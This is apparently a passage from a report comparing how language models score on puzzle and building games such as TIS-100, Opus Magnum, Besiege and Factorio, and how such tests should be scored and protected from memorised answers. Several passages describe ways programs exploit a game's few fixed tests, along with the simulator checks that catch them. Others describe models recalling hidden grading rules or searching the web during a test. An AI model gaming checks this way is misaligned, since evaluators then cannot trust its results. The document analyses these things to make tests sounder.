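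| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 | 22 h 7 min | $8.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5 h 58 min | $58.17 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 7 h 46 min | $269.48 |

Four models tied at 14 levels solved, and all four missed Sunken Temple, but they differed in speed and cost. Fable 5 was more than three times as fast as Sol, and Sol cost about half as much as Opus 5. The model in the table that solved the fewest levels cost the most, because it kept trying levels where it was making no progress. Migdał and Grabowski say in *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good* that it was costing $7 a minute at its peak before they stopped it.

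Time and cost are useful to anyone choosing a model, and they don't require a judgement about what makes a good solution. But they measure the effort spent on solving the level, whereas cycles and area in Opus Magnum measure the solution itself. A fast, cheap model could still win with a needlessly long sequence of moves. Cost also depends on the companies' prices, and time on how busy their servers are, so both are harder to compare across years than the number of levels solved.

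### ISA-Bench and what its pass mark leaves out

Pola and colleagues chose pass-or-fail marking for TIS-100 and four similar games. Each game has its own small set of instructions, and the model gets a full description of it. Of the 14 models tested, Gemma-4 31B did best:

| Game | What the model has to build | Tasks | Solved by Gemma-4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Resource Machine | Programs that carry values one at a time from an input belt to an output belt | 36 | 32 |
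| SIC-1 | Programs made from a single instruction, which subtracts and may then jump | 31 | 13 |
| BOX-256 | Programs that draw a picture in the same memory that holds the program | 10 | 0 |
| MHRD | Circuits made from one kind of logic gate | 8 | 8 |
| TIS-100 | Programs for several nodes that run at once | 7 | 3 |

Gemma solved 56 of the 92 tasks with up to five attempts per task, and 23 on the first attempt. Nine of the 14 models solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. No model solved more than three TIS-100 tasks, and none solved any BOX-256 tasks.

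These results are weak evidence about the strongest models. Pola and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, and all were fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They also limited each answer, including the model's reasoning, to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and many first attempts reached that limit before the model had written any program. In a different setup, Wincon's strongest models solved nearly every TIS-100 puzzle.

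The pass mark doesn't depend on how many cycles, nodes or instructions a program uses. Gemma solved the doubling task at the first attempt, but a faster program would have earned the same single point. The mark also doesn't measure how close a failed program came to being correct. The 14 models made 98 first attempts at TIS-100 tasks, and six succeeded. The 92 failures all scored zero, including 47 that were not valid programs and 43 that were valid but gave wrong output.

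To study the failures, Pola and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rate the last attempt at each unsolved task from 0 to 3, once for its plan and once for its code. Solved tasks automatically got full marks for both. On TIS-100, GPT-5.5's ratings averaged 1.97 for plans and 1.13 for code, and Opus's averaged 2.08 and 1.07. This suggests that models often had a reasonable idea but couldn't turn it into a working program. On BOX-256, however, GPT-5.5 gave the plans an average of 1.44, while Opus gave the same plans 2.83. Supporters of pass-or-fail marking could cite this disagreement as a warning that, unlike the verifier's result, a grade for quality may depend on who gives it, unless the quality is something a simulator can count.

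An exact checker can sometimes give more detail without such a judge. Pencil Puzzle Bench has 300 pencil puzzles, the family of logic puzzles that includes Sudoku. Its software checks each step of a solution, so an evaluator can see where the model first broke a rule, even though each puzzle has only one correct solution.

### Clumsy solutions and full marks

Supporters of open-ended scoring reply that a solved mark doesn't distinguish a clumsy solution from an excellent one, as the TIS-100 programs show. A model can also pass a level it has misunderstood. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for it to win anyway. On the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes, it kept this belief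 and never recovered.

A finer score might not have revealed this mistake, since 37 actions may look efficient. The analysts found it by reading the model's reasoning alongside its moves. The example therefore supports inspecting solutions more than it supports scoring them on a continuous scale.

ARC-AGI-3 shows more directly how a score ceiling can hide differences in performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the setup that preserves its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Almost none of this advantage is reflected in the score, because a model that matched the baseline on every level would get 100%, the same as a model that needed a quarter of the actions. If ARC Prize removed the ceiling, the same games could keep distinguishing between models, at least until the solutions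 were as short as possible. ARC Prize set the limit on each level to prevent one lucky exploit, such as a way to finish a 20-action level in two, from distorting a game's score.

Tests with a maximum score can also saturate quickly. Ten models in ARC Prize's table, released between June and November 2026, all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Migdał and Grabowski note that a year before their first results, Claude Sonnet 4 could finish only the introductory level of Baba Is You. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 99.95% in under six months. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, had told Push to Talk that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would saturate it, and that a big AI lab would not solve it just by spending money and compute.

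One defence of fixed tests is that a test has served its purpose once models score near the maximum, and evaluators can then write a harder one. The foundation has done so twice, and Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. But each new test has its own scale, so nobody can compare 30% on ARC-AGI-3 directly with 30% on ARC-AGI-1. Keeping the old puzzles would preserve the comparison, but it would also give developers more time to train on similar ones. Supporters of fixed tests want both fresh puzzles and results that stay comparable for years, which is hard to achieve when models improve this fast.

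## How sixteen models did on TIS-100

Wincon tested sixteen language models on TIS-100. They found 133 new frontier points on 18 of the 55 puzzles and set three outright speed records.

### The test

Wincon gave each model the game and its manual, withheld the players' leaderboard, and told the model to keep improving its programs. The test used the 47 puzzles in the game and eight from community tournaments, with a time limit that depended on difficulty:

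| Difficulty | Puzzles | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 | 10 minutes |
| Medium | 17 | 30 minutes |
| Hard | 19 | 45 minutes |

Each model had one scored attempt at each puzzle, a working session from which more than one program could count. The model first had to find a program that worked, and could then spend the remaining time looking for faster or smaller ones. A model that used all its time would spend just under 26 hours on the whole set. Claude Opus 5.5 found 72 new frontier points on 11 puzzles, an average of more than six per session on those puzzles.

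### What counted as a new frontier point

Wincon froze its copy of the leaderboard on October 15, 2026, before submitting any of the models' programs, and counted new frontier points against that copy. This gave every model the same target and kept out anything players later learned from the models' programs.

The requirement to pass 100,000 tests matters because the game's own tests are easy to exploit. The game scores each program on three fixed tests per puzzle. If none of the three contains a zero, for example, a program can leave out the instructions that handle zero and end up shorter than any correct program.

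Players have rules against this too. arpy0 (2025) announced a monthly TIS-100 contest that uses killerbee13's simulator to flag cheats. Besides the usual cheat flag, the simulator has a second one for programs that pass fewer than 5% of the random tests, which it treats as a sign that the player made no real effort. It also fails a program that takes more than five times as long on a random test as on the slowest of the three fixed tests used for scoring. Otherwise a player could write a program that was fast on those three tests and very slow on all others.

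Passing 100,000 tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, but it leaves little room for this kind of trick. If a program fails on a share p of possible inputs, and the tests are random and independent, its chance of passing them all is

(1 − p)<sup>100,000</sup>

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing, but one that fails on one input in a million would pass about 90% of the time.

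### The ranking

Wincon ranks the models by the number of puzzles on which they found at least one new frontier point. These are the top ten:

| Model | Puzzles with new points | Puzzles solved (of 55) | Record proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 55 | 77.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 55 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | 54 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 53 | 69.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 54 | 75.6 |
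| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 52 | 70.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 | 52 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 53 | 66.0 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 1 | 49 | 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 45 | 53.7 |

GLM-5.3 also found new points on one puzzle. Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3, GPT-6 Luna and MiMo-V2.6-Pro found none.

The order near the top is uncertain. A model that succeeds on 11 of 55 puzzles has a standard error of about three puzzles, so the difference between that score and Gemini 4 Argon's 8 could be due to chance. Comparing models on the same puzzles removes some of this noise, but each model attempted each puzzle only once, so we can't tell how much the results would change on a second run. The gap between the two leaders and the models with one new puzzle or none is much harder to explain by chance.

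### Many new trade-offs and few records

Each of the 55 puzzles has three records, for the fewest known cycles, nodes and instructions, which makes 165 in total. Wincon reports that the models beat three of these records, all for cycles. Their other new frontier points were trade-offs among the three measures that set no record on any one of them.

The records were for cycles, probably because cycle counts are large and can fall by small steps. Niksic's *Coderman*, a player's collection of solutions, lists a program for the doubling puzzle that uses 160 cycles, 4 nodes and 6 instructions. A small change in timing could save one of those cycles, but no solution can use fewer than four nodes.

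Even the cycle count can't go much below 80 on a puzzle this simple. Niksic's program has the same number of nodes and instructions as the simple solution described earlier, which outputs a number every four cycles, so the test must contain about forty numbers. The last node needs two cycles to send out each one. The five-node program outputs a number every two cycles, so it is already close to the minimum.

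On other puzzles, several models found frontier points that the players had missed. Counting each puzzle once per model, the models did this 54 times, but on only 18 different puzzles, an average of three models per puzzle. If each model's successes had been spread randomly across the puzzles, they would have covered about 36. Whether a model found a new point therefore depended heavily on the puzzle. Claude Haiku 5.5 failed to solve ten puzzles but still found a new frontier point on one of the others.

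One possible reason is that players had worked less on some puzzles, such as those from tournaments. This can't be the whole explanation, because there were only eight tournament puzzles, so at least ten of the 18 came from the game itself. Another is that players may have looked mostly for records. Biggieblog recalls that the TIS-100 leaderboard once had four categories per puzzle. A leaderboard like that gives players little reason to publish a program that is good on every score but wins no category.

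The totals of 133 points and 18 puzzles also combine the work of sixteen models. The best single models found something new on 11 puzzles, or one in five. Models other than the two leaders contributed at least 29 of the 133 points.

### Why the model with more new points did not clearly win

Claude Opus 5.5 found 72 new frontier points and GPT-6 Astra found 32, but Wincon concludes that the data doesn't show which model is better. One reason is that counting points doesn't measure the size of each improvement. A model may be able to get several frontier points from one good idea by trading a few cycles for an instruction, then a few more for another.

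Wincon therefore also calculated the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a model's programs cover. The evaluator chooses a poor set of scores as a reference point, and then measures the region between that point and the model's programs. It is easiest to see with two metrics. If the reference point is 200 cycles and 20 instructions, the area that one program covers is

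(200 − cycles) × (20 − instructions)

and where the areas of several programs overlap, the overlap counts once.

Suppose one model has a single program that takes 85 cycles and 11 instructions. It covers 115 × 9 = 1,035. Another model has three programs: one with 140 cycles and 8 instructions, one with 150 and 7, and one with 160 and 6. The first covers 60 × 12 = 720, and the other two add only 50 and 40, for a total of 810. None of the four programs beats another on both cycles and instructions, so the second model has three times as many frontier points as the first, but it covers less.

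Moving the reference point can reverse this result. At 200 cycles and 12 instructions, the single program covers 115 and the other three cover 330. A hypervolume lead under one setting would therefore be weak evidence. Astra led under all six settings that Wincon tried, which makes it more likely that its programs were better overall, even though Opus had more new programs.

### What separated the other models

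Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol show a similar difference. Sonnet got past the players with new points on seven puzzles and Sol on six, but Sol was closer to the players on average, with a record proximity 5.7 points higher. With counts this small, Sonnet's lead of one puzzle could easily be chance, so it is only a weak reason to prefer Sonnet for making discoveries. An evaluator who wanted consistently efficient programs would prefer Sol.

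Unsolved puzzles can explain only part of the gap between weaker and stronger models. Haiku's record proximity was 23.5 points below Opus's. Even if Wincon's average counted each of Haiku's ten unsolved puzzles as zero, Haiku would have averaged about 65.6 on the 45 it solved, still well below Opus's 77.2. At least about half of the gap would then come from Haiku writing less efficient programs for the puzzles it solved.

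No model came close to matching the players overall. The best record proximity was 78.0, well short of 100. A model that is well behind the players on average can still be ahead of them in a few places, because one new trade-off is enough for a frontier point.

### What players did with the programs

Wincon reports that players started working from the models' programs within days and improved on most of them. If those improvements beat the originals outright, fewer than half of the models' programs are still on the frontier. The count of 133 comes from comparing the models' programs with the October 15 leaderboard.

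Players were used to working this way. In arpy0's contest, entrants have eleven days to compete for the fewest cycles, nodes or instructions, and the organiser then releases every entry so the community can optimise it further. A player who starts from a released program already has its main idea and can look for a wasted cycle or add a trick from elsewhere.

The players' quick response is hard to count as a win over the models, because the players could study the models' programs, whereas Wincon had withheld the players' programs from the models and given them at most 45 minutes per puzzle. A fairer test of optimising skill would be to give a model the current leaderboard and several days, and count how many of the players' programs it could improve. The response does show that the models had often stopped short of the best version of their own ideas, and that experienced players found those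 ideas useful to build on.

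## How models did in games of building machines and factories

TIS-100 takes place on a grid, but the player solves it by writing short lines of code. In other games the player must place parts in space so that they meet at the right moment, stay upright or pass materials along without jamming. Biggieblog's *Defeating Refined Bronze (and losing a cow bet)* calls Opus Magnum and games like it "recreational engineering". Evaluators have tested models on Opus Magnum and at least three other building games, and each time they had to decide how to score a machine or factory numerically.

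### Opus Magnum and the human best

In June 2026, Robert Haisfield presented a test in which models play campaign puzzles from Opus Magnum, which scores alchemy machines on cost, cycles and area. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a GLM model beat Claude Opus 4.8, which did poorly.

On June 19, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks AI test results, listed an "Opus Magnum Bench" that is probably Haisfield's test. Published descriptions of the scoring are short, but each model gets one percentage based on whether its machines work and how close they come to the most efficient human designs. Claude Fable 5 led 17 models with 60.15%. Three weeks later, the newsletter reported that GPT-5.6 Sol led with 70.86%. Sol ran at a setting called "xHigh" and Fable 5 at "High", so part of the difference may come from extra thinking.

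The newsletter gives no formula for these percentages, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose the test averages over the 36 puzzles of the original campaign and gives zero for an unsolved one. A model would then score 60% if it solved 24 puzzles and reached 90% of the human best on each, or if it solved all 36 and reached 60% on each. Claude Opus 4.8 could have done badly because its machines didn't work or because they worked slowly. Wincon avoided this problem on TIS-100 by reporting the number of solved puzzles separately from how close the solutions came to the record.

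The test's choice of human record also matters. According to biggieblog's *Conquering the Final Cycle*, players have now built a machine with the lowest possible cycle count for every campaign puzzle. By January 2018, three months after the game came out, they had worked out the theoretical minimums and reached them on 32 of the 36 puzzles. A player called rebix, with help from several others, reached the minimum on the last remaining puzzle, Alcohol Separation.

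So if the test scores only cycles, no model can score above 100%. The advantage over the TIS-100 comparison is that a model's distance from the record would also be its distance from the best possible result. The disadvantage is that a model could never set a record or get credit for new trade-offs.

### Besiege and the behaviour of a machine

In Besiege, the player builds machines out of blocks, wheels, springs and hinges, and a physics simulation determines whether they work. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the game into a test with seven kinds of task: movement, throwing, delivery, jumping, lifting, flying and gearing. Each machine's score depends on what it does in the simulator, such as how far a vehicle travels or how far a catapult throws a boulder.

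The model has to describe its machine in text. Besiege's own files list the position and rotation of every block, and the game works out the connections from which blocks touch, so a small error in one number can detach a wheel. Zhang and colleagues replaced the coordinates with a construction tree. The model starts from a root block and adds one part at a time. For each part, it gives the type, the existing part to attach it to, the face to use and the direction the new part should point. Springs and braces have two ends, so they get two attachments. Software then converts the tree into an ordinary game file and runs it. Models did substantially better with the tree than with coordinates.

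The machine runs without a driver. It settles under gravity, and then its powered parts switch on according to a fixed schedule that the model is given in advance, so the score mainly reflects the machine's design. If each machine had its own finely tuned controller, a high score might come from better steering, and comparisons between machines would be unfair. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that involve picking things up.

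Before a machine runs, software checks that it can read the model's description and that the parts fit together. A machine that fails either check scores zero. Zhang and colleagues report both the average and the highest score over a fixed number of attempts, and models can rank differently on the two. Suppose nine of model A's ten catapults collapse and the other throws a boulder 100 metres, while all ten of model B's throw it 30 metres. Model A has the higher maximum, 100 against 30, but model B has the higher average, 30 against 10. The maximum is more useful to someone who can test every design and keep the best, while the average is more useful to someone who gets only one try.

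Players' records in puzzle games are maximums too, since players don't submit their failed machines to leaderboards. Evaluators can therefore reasonably compare a record with a model's best machine, as long as they also report how many tries the model had. One chart in the Besiege study makes a less even comparison, dividing the models' best scores by the average score of experienced players. A model at 100% would have matched an experienced player's typical score but might still be well short of that player's best. Zhang and colleagues use the players' average only to give readers a sense of scale.

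Strong models produced recognisable machines, some of which worked. Their vehicles often had stable bases and powered wheels that faced the right way. Their launchers sometimes had pivots, counterweights and a holder for the boulder. Machines often failed because a part pointed the wrong way, a support was missing or the model had attached something to the wrong block. Formatting errors were rarely the cause. Sometimes a model described a sensible mechanism in its reasoning but then wrote out a machine that didn't match it.

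Pola and colleagues, using AI judges, found a similar gap between plans and code on TIS-100. In Besiege, the simulator shows what the finished machine does, such as whether a catapult with all the right parts still drops its boulder, so the evidence doesn't depend only on a judge's opinion of the plan.

Zhang and colleagues also let models revise their machines. One agent designs a machine, another criticises it, and a third proposes several edits at each step. The simulator tests the edits, and the process continues from the best one. Revision helped, especially when the model could see what had gone wrong, for example that the boulder had never left its holder. The score alone was less useful, because the distance a catapult throws a boulder doesn't show which joint to fix.

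Dividing the work among agents helped when the overall plan was good. One agent split the machine into modules, and others built them in turn. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score, but weaker models sometimes started from a flawed plan, and the later agents then worked on improving the wrong mechanism. The researchers also trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, using the simulator's scores as the reward. With the same number of attempts, its best machine was better after training than before. These models are now well behind the frontier, but the results show that a simulator's score can guide improvement as well as measure it.

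### The Incredible Machine 2 and the trouble with a mouse

In *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability*, Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein (2026) tested five models on The Incredible Machine 2, a game from a 1990s series about absurd chain reactions. In one machine, a bowling ball lands on a seesaw and launches a cat towards a mouse. The fleeing mouse turns a flywheel, which drives a generator that powers an electric mixer. The models see screenshots of the game and have to place parts with the mouse pointer. Human judges decide whether a model has solved the puzzle, and they give no extra credit for elegance.

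None of the five models solved any of the six full puzzles, so this part of the test did not show which was better. With only six puzzles, even a model that could solve a third of such puzzles would fail all six about 9% of the time.

The easier parts of the test were more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at understanding what objects do and predicting what would happen, while Qwen3-VL did best at locating and handling them. Gemini and GPT-5 mini could usually recognise an object and point to roughly the right place, but they rounded their coordinates to the nearest ten, which isn't accurate enough to place a part precisely. No model completed a task that combined several basic actions, such as placing one part and flipping another.

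All five models were small or older, and much of their trouble was with using the mouse, so the scores of zero are poor evidence about whether current models can design a chain reaction. A version of the game that accepted written instructions, as the Besiege test does, would test this more directly.

### Factorio with a target and without one

In Factorio, the player starts on a map with raw materials such as iron ore, coal and water. The player builds mines, furnaces and assembling machines to turn these into increasingly complex goods, and conveyor belts to carry materials between the machines. The usual goal is to launch a rocket, but the player can keep expanding the factory indefinitely.

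*Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) introduces software that lets a model play Factorio by writing short Python programs. One program might find the nearest iron ore, place a drill on it, put a chest where the drill drops the ore and check that the drill is running. The model then reads the output or error messages and writes the next program. The software has two modes, with very different scoring for the same game.

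The lab play mode has 24 set tasks, and in each the model must build a production line for a particular item. The easiest item, iron ore, takes at most two machines, and the hardest takes close to a hundred. The model starts with all the parts and technologies it needs and has 128 steps. After every step, the software measures what the factory makes in 60 seconds of game time. The model passes if the factory makes more than 16 items, or more than 250 units if the product is a fluid.

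Like other fixed-goal tests, this one records only whether a model reached the target, not by how much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet built a plastic factory that made 40 bars in 60 seconds, but a factory that made 17 would also have passed. The factory has to reach the target only once, so a model that reached it and then broke the factory would still pass. On the harder tasks, models often made quick progress and then damaged what they had built while trying to extend it.

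In the other mode, open play, the model has 5,000 steps to build the largest factory it can. The main result is the production score, based on the value of everything the factory makes. Goods that take more stages to produce are worth more. The raw materials for the plastic factory were worth 224 points, and turning them into plastic brought the score to 352. Hopkins and colleagues also count milestones: the new kinds of item a model makes and the technologies it researches.

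The production score has no fixed maximum and doesn't need a human record for comparison. Hopkins and colleagues chose Factorio because they expected tests with a natural end point to saturate. A new factory might handle 30 resources a minute and an advanced one millions a second, so models' scores can differ by factors of ten.

The two measures gave different impressions of the 2025 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median production score of 293,206 and reached 28 milestones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54,998 and reached 26. By value, Claude produced more than five times as much, yet it was only two milestones ahead. Part of the explanation may be that progress in Factorio quickly gets expensive. Hopkins and colleagues estimate the cost of research at tier N as roughly

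1,000 × 2<sup>N − 1</sup>

Each tier requires twice the resources of the one before, so ten times the resources are enough for only about three more tiers. Counting milestones would therefore make two models look similar even when one had clearly produced more.

Open play also tested whether a model could choose sensible goals. Claude unlocked electric mining drills through research about 3,000 steps into the game, and its iron plate output then rose. DeepSeek-V3 made fewer complex goods than its results on lab play's set tasks suggested it could. Hopkins and colleagues think it was weaker at choosing goals, which lab play doesn't test because the evaluator chooses them.

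These factories were primitive by the standards of experienced players. Claude did better than any other model on the set tasks but completed only 7 of the 24. Even the best models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when an item had over three ingredients. In open play, they failed to automate the production of electronic circuits, which players need early in the game.

### A rocket that depended on hand-carried supplies

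Madden (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol launched a rocket after 13.5 hours of game time. Sol ran at a low thinking level in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a map with no hostile creatures. It controlled the game through Python, but Madden's software gave it the same limits as a human player, so it could reach only nearby objects and couldn't see unexplored parts of the map.

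This was a large advance on the 2025 results. Hopkins and colleagues estimated that a rocket launch takes about ten million raw resources, and their models could not even automate circuits. The two tests used different software and gave the models different amounts of time, so the improvement isn't due to the model alone. But Madden had also tried GPT-5.5, which failed to use transport belts at all. Sol did so much better that Madden dropped a plan to stop the run after the "blue science" stage of research.

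Sol's progress slowed considerably later. It failed to connect some of its production systems, so it repeatedly carried supplies between areas of the factory. According to Madden, it could not have launched the rocket without doing this.

Sol launched a rocket, but it did not build a factory that could supply a launch without items being carried by hand. Carrying by hand can make sense for a player who wants only one rocket, since moving a few loads may take less time than laying a long belt. But Sol had to keep doing it, and production in the unconnected areas depended on its return. With working belts, those areas could have kept producing while Sol built something else.

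A production score would show only part of this weakness. It counts an item the same whether a belt or the player delivered the ingredients, so carrying supplies lowers the score only by using up time. The 60-second check in lab play is a better test because it measures the factory's output between the model's actions, but a machine could still run for a minute on supplies the player had just dropped off. A stricter test would leave the factory alone for an hour and count what it produced.

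Opus Magnum and the Besiege test don't need this extra check because the builder can't help once the machine starts. If an Opus Magnum arm drops an atom in the wrong place, the player has to stop the machine and change the design. In Factorio the player takes part in production throughout, so the 13.5 hours resulted from both Sol's factory and its deliveries.

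## Whether an open solution space defeats memorised answers

A huge number of possible solutions does little to prevent recall if the best ones are easy to find online. A TIS-100 puzzle allows up to about 10<sup>782</sup> programs, but a model needs to remember only one good program, and players have published good ones for years.

### What a model may have learned in training

In the simplest case, a model memorises a complete solution. A model whose training data included a record-setting TIS-100 program might reproduce it when given the same puzzle, but this would help only with that puzzle.

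A model may also have memorised a trick, such as splitting a stream of numbers between two nodes in TIS-100 or carrying four atoms on one arm in Opus Magnum. A trick can help even with a puzzle with no published solution, but the model still has to work out where it applies and build the rest of the solution.

A model may have practised on so many similar puzzles that it has become good at them without remembering the solution to any one of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of memorised test answers, separates such practice from leaked answers, using "benchleaking" for test items that enter the training data and "benchmaxxing" for training aimed at a test without its actual items.

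Human players learn tricks from each other and improve with practice, which isn't considered cheating. Whether learned tricks and practice spoil a model's score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They are a legitimate part of being good at TIS-100, but they make the score a worse guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem. *Cards Against Contamination* takes a strict view. It criticises most tests based on two-player games for using popular ones such as chess, whose best strategies are widely available online, and so introduces a new trading card game.

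### What players have published

Opus Magnum players set up their archive so that others could copy from it. In October 2017, a Reddit user called Obyekt started a leaderboard that required an animation with every entry. According to Biggieblog, this let anyone replicate or improve the design. Since 2021, a website by the player F43nd1r has kept downloadable solution files alongside the animations.

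The TIS-100 leaderboard is on GitHub, which hosts public code repositories. Many developers train their models on such repositories, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). TIS-100 is probably more exposed than Opus Magnum, because TIS-100 solutions are short texts, while a model would have to work out the parts and timing of an Opus Magnum machine from an animation or a specialised file. Wincon withheld the leaderboard during the test, but the models may already have learned solutions from it in training.

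Still, a model may have seen a solution without being able to recall it. In ProgramBench, a coding test, an agent must write a replacement for a program that it can run but not read. The originals are open-source, so some may have been in the training data. *ProgramBench Vetted*, by the company Vetto, argues that a model which has read the code may still be unable to recall it from the program's behaviour alone. The same could be true of a model that has read a TIS-100 program and later sees only the puzzle. But TIS-100 programs are much shorter than the software in ProgramBench, and a model that remembers most of one can run it, see where it fails and repair the rest.

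### How much recall would raise a score

Suppose a model has memorised solutions to 30% of the items in a test, and those items are no harder or easier than the rest. On a fixed-answer benchmark, it would get 50% without using its memory. With it, the model gets all the memorised items right and half of the others:

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%

Now suppose that the test grades each solution from 0 to 1. The model's own solutions average 0.6 and the ones it recalls average 0.9. Its score rises from 0.60 to

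0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69

Recall adds 15 points to the fixed-answer score and 9 to the graded score. The graded score rises less, but the number of possible solutions has nothing to do with it. Both increases follow the same formula:

increase = share memorised × (quality of recalled solutions − quality of own solutions)

Graded scoring does better in this example because the model already gets partial credit for its own work, and because the solutions it recalls aren't perfect. If it recalled the records, which have a quality of 1, and its own solutions averaged 0.5, the graded score would also rise by 15 points.

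GPT-6 Astra's record proximity on TIS-100 was 78.0. If that figure is a simple average over the puzzles, a model that recalled the players' records on 30% of them could reach it even if its own programs averaged only 68.6 on the rest. That 9.4-point difference is larger than the 8.1-point gap between Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 69.9. Recall could therefore change the ranking, though this calculation is not evidence that Astra recalled anything.

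Recall can also hide differences between models. If two models' own solutions average 0.6 and 0.5, and both models recall solutions scoring 0.9 for the same 30% of puzzles, the gap between their averages shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues more generally that leaked items become worse at separating models, so more of the useful information comes from hard items that haven't leaked.

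### Results better than anything in the archive

Wincon's count of new frontier points is much better protected against memorised answers than record proximity is. A copied program has the same scores as the original, so it ties with a player's solution and doesn't count. None of the 133 new points can therefore be a plain copy of a program that was on the leaderboard on October 15, 2026.

A model could still have taken most of such a program from a player. It might recall a record program and find a way to save one cycle, or it might have seen a program that someone posted on a forum but never submitted to the leaderboard.

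A model might also combine two known designs, as players do. In Opus Magnum, the player madmaster built a machine for the puzzle Quintessential Medium that finishes the required six products in 24 cycles, then switches to different machinery that runs at the best possible long-term rate. Biggieblog says it combines the cycles record with one of biggieblog's own older solutions. The machine held a record for its combination of scores, although both halves were based on earlier work. The credits for the Purified Gold record also show players building on each other's designs. Reaper392 cited stealth_elephant as an inspiration, stealth_elephant cited NoHatCoder, and NoHatCoder cited Entity_.

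It would be odd to demand more originality from models than from the players whose records they are trying to beat. A new frontier point is evidence of a new result, but someone would have to study the program to find out whether it also contains a new idea. Each of the two leading models found new points on 11 puzzles. On the other 44, a player's program tied or beat everything that model wrote, so the scores alone can't rule out copying.

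### Testing on puzzles newer than the model

One way to rule out recall is to use puzzles that did not exist when the model was trained. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 23,777 riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange, each with its posting date. These puzzles have fixed answers, but the method would work for any kind of puzzle. The collection includes 254 puzzles posted in May and June 2026, and the researchers tested nine models on 56 of them and 199 older ones.

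All nine models scored 6 to 24 percentage points lower on the new puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. This suggests that the models had memorised answers to the older puzzles, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the new puzzles may be harder. Because there were so few new puzzles, only the three largest drops were more than twice their standard error.

The models with those three drops are Grok 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The developers of Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 give June 2026 as the end of their training data, so these models may have seen the "new" puzzles too. Their scores dropped by an average of about 15 points, compared with about 11 for the six models whose training data ended earlier. If memory were the main cause, the six earlier models would be expected to drop more. Scores didn't decline steadily before the cutoff either, and six of the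 nine models did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on the oldest ones.

Sharma and colleagues also withheld the pictures from 100 puzzles that came with them. GPT-6.1 Sol still solved 28%. It probably solved some of these from the text alone rather than from memory, because it solved 32% of the puzzles posted after its training data ended, compared with 26% of those from 2020 or earlier.

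An evaluator could apply the date check to an open-ended game by using puzzles from recent tournaments. But players would have had little time to improve their solutions, so a model that beat the record would have achieved less than on an old puzzle.

### Reading transcripts and asking models what they remember

The Baba Is You transcripts contain no sign of recall. Migdał and Grabowski call this a sharp contrast with SWE-bench Verified, in which models have to fix 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects.

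OpenAI had found clear signs of recall on that test. While working on one task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a parameter was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. The task description did not ask for this parameter, but the hidden tests required it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID number alone, and gave the correct line numbers.

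OpenAI's investigation was more demanding because it actively tried to draw out memories, whereas Migdał and Grabowski looked at what models wrote while playing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* shows how much this difference can matter. It tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and checked whether the model stated grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests. The model stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them. When asked instead to list its instructions, it included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks.

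The model may have guessed some of these rules. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the vocal ranges that the model listed, which the hidden test checks, are close to textbook knowledge. But the earlier Kimi K3 listed hidden rules on only 6 of the 66 tasks, and guessing doesn't easily explain such a large difference between two versions of a model. The clean transcripts from Baba Is You are therefore good evidence against obvious recall, but questioning the models directly would be a stronger test.

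A model can also look up a published solution instead of recalling it. Migdał and Grabowski noticed that Gemini was sometimes quick with one tool because it searched the web. An evaluator has to block internet access as well as check for memorised answers.

### Comparing a model's output with the archive

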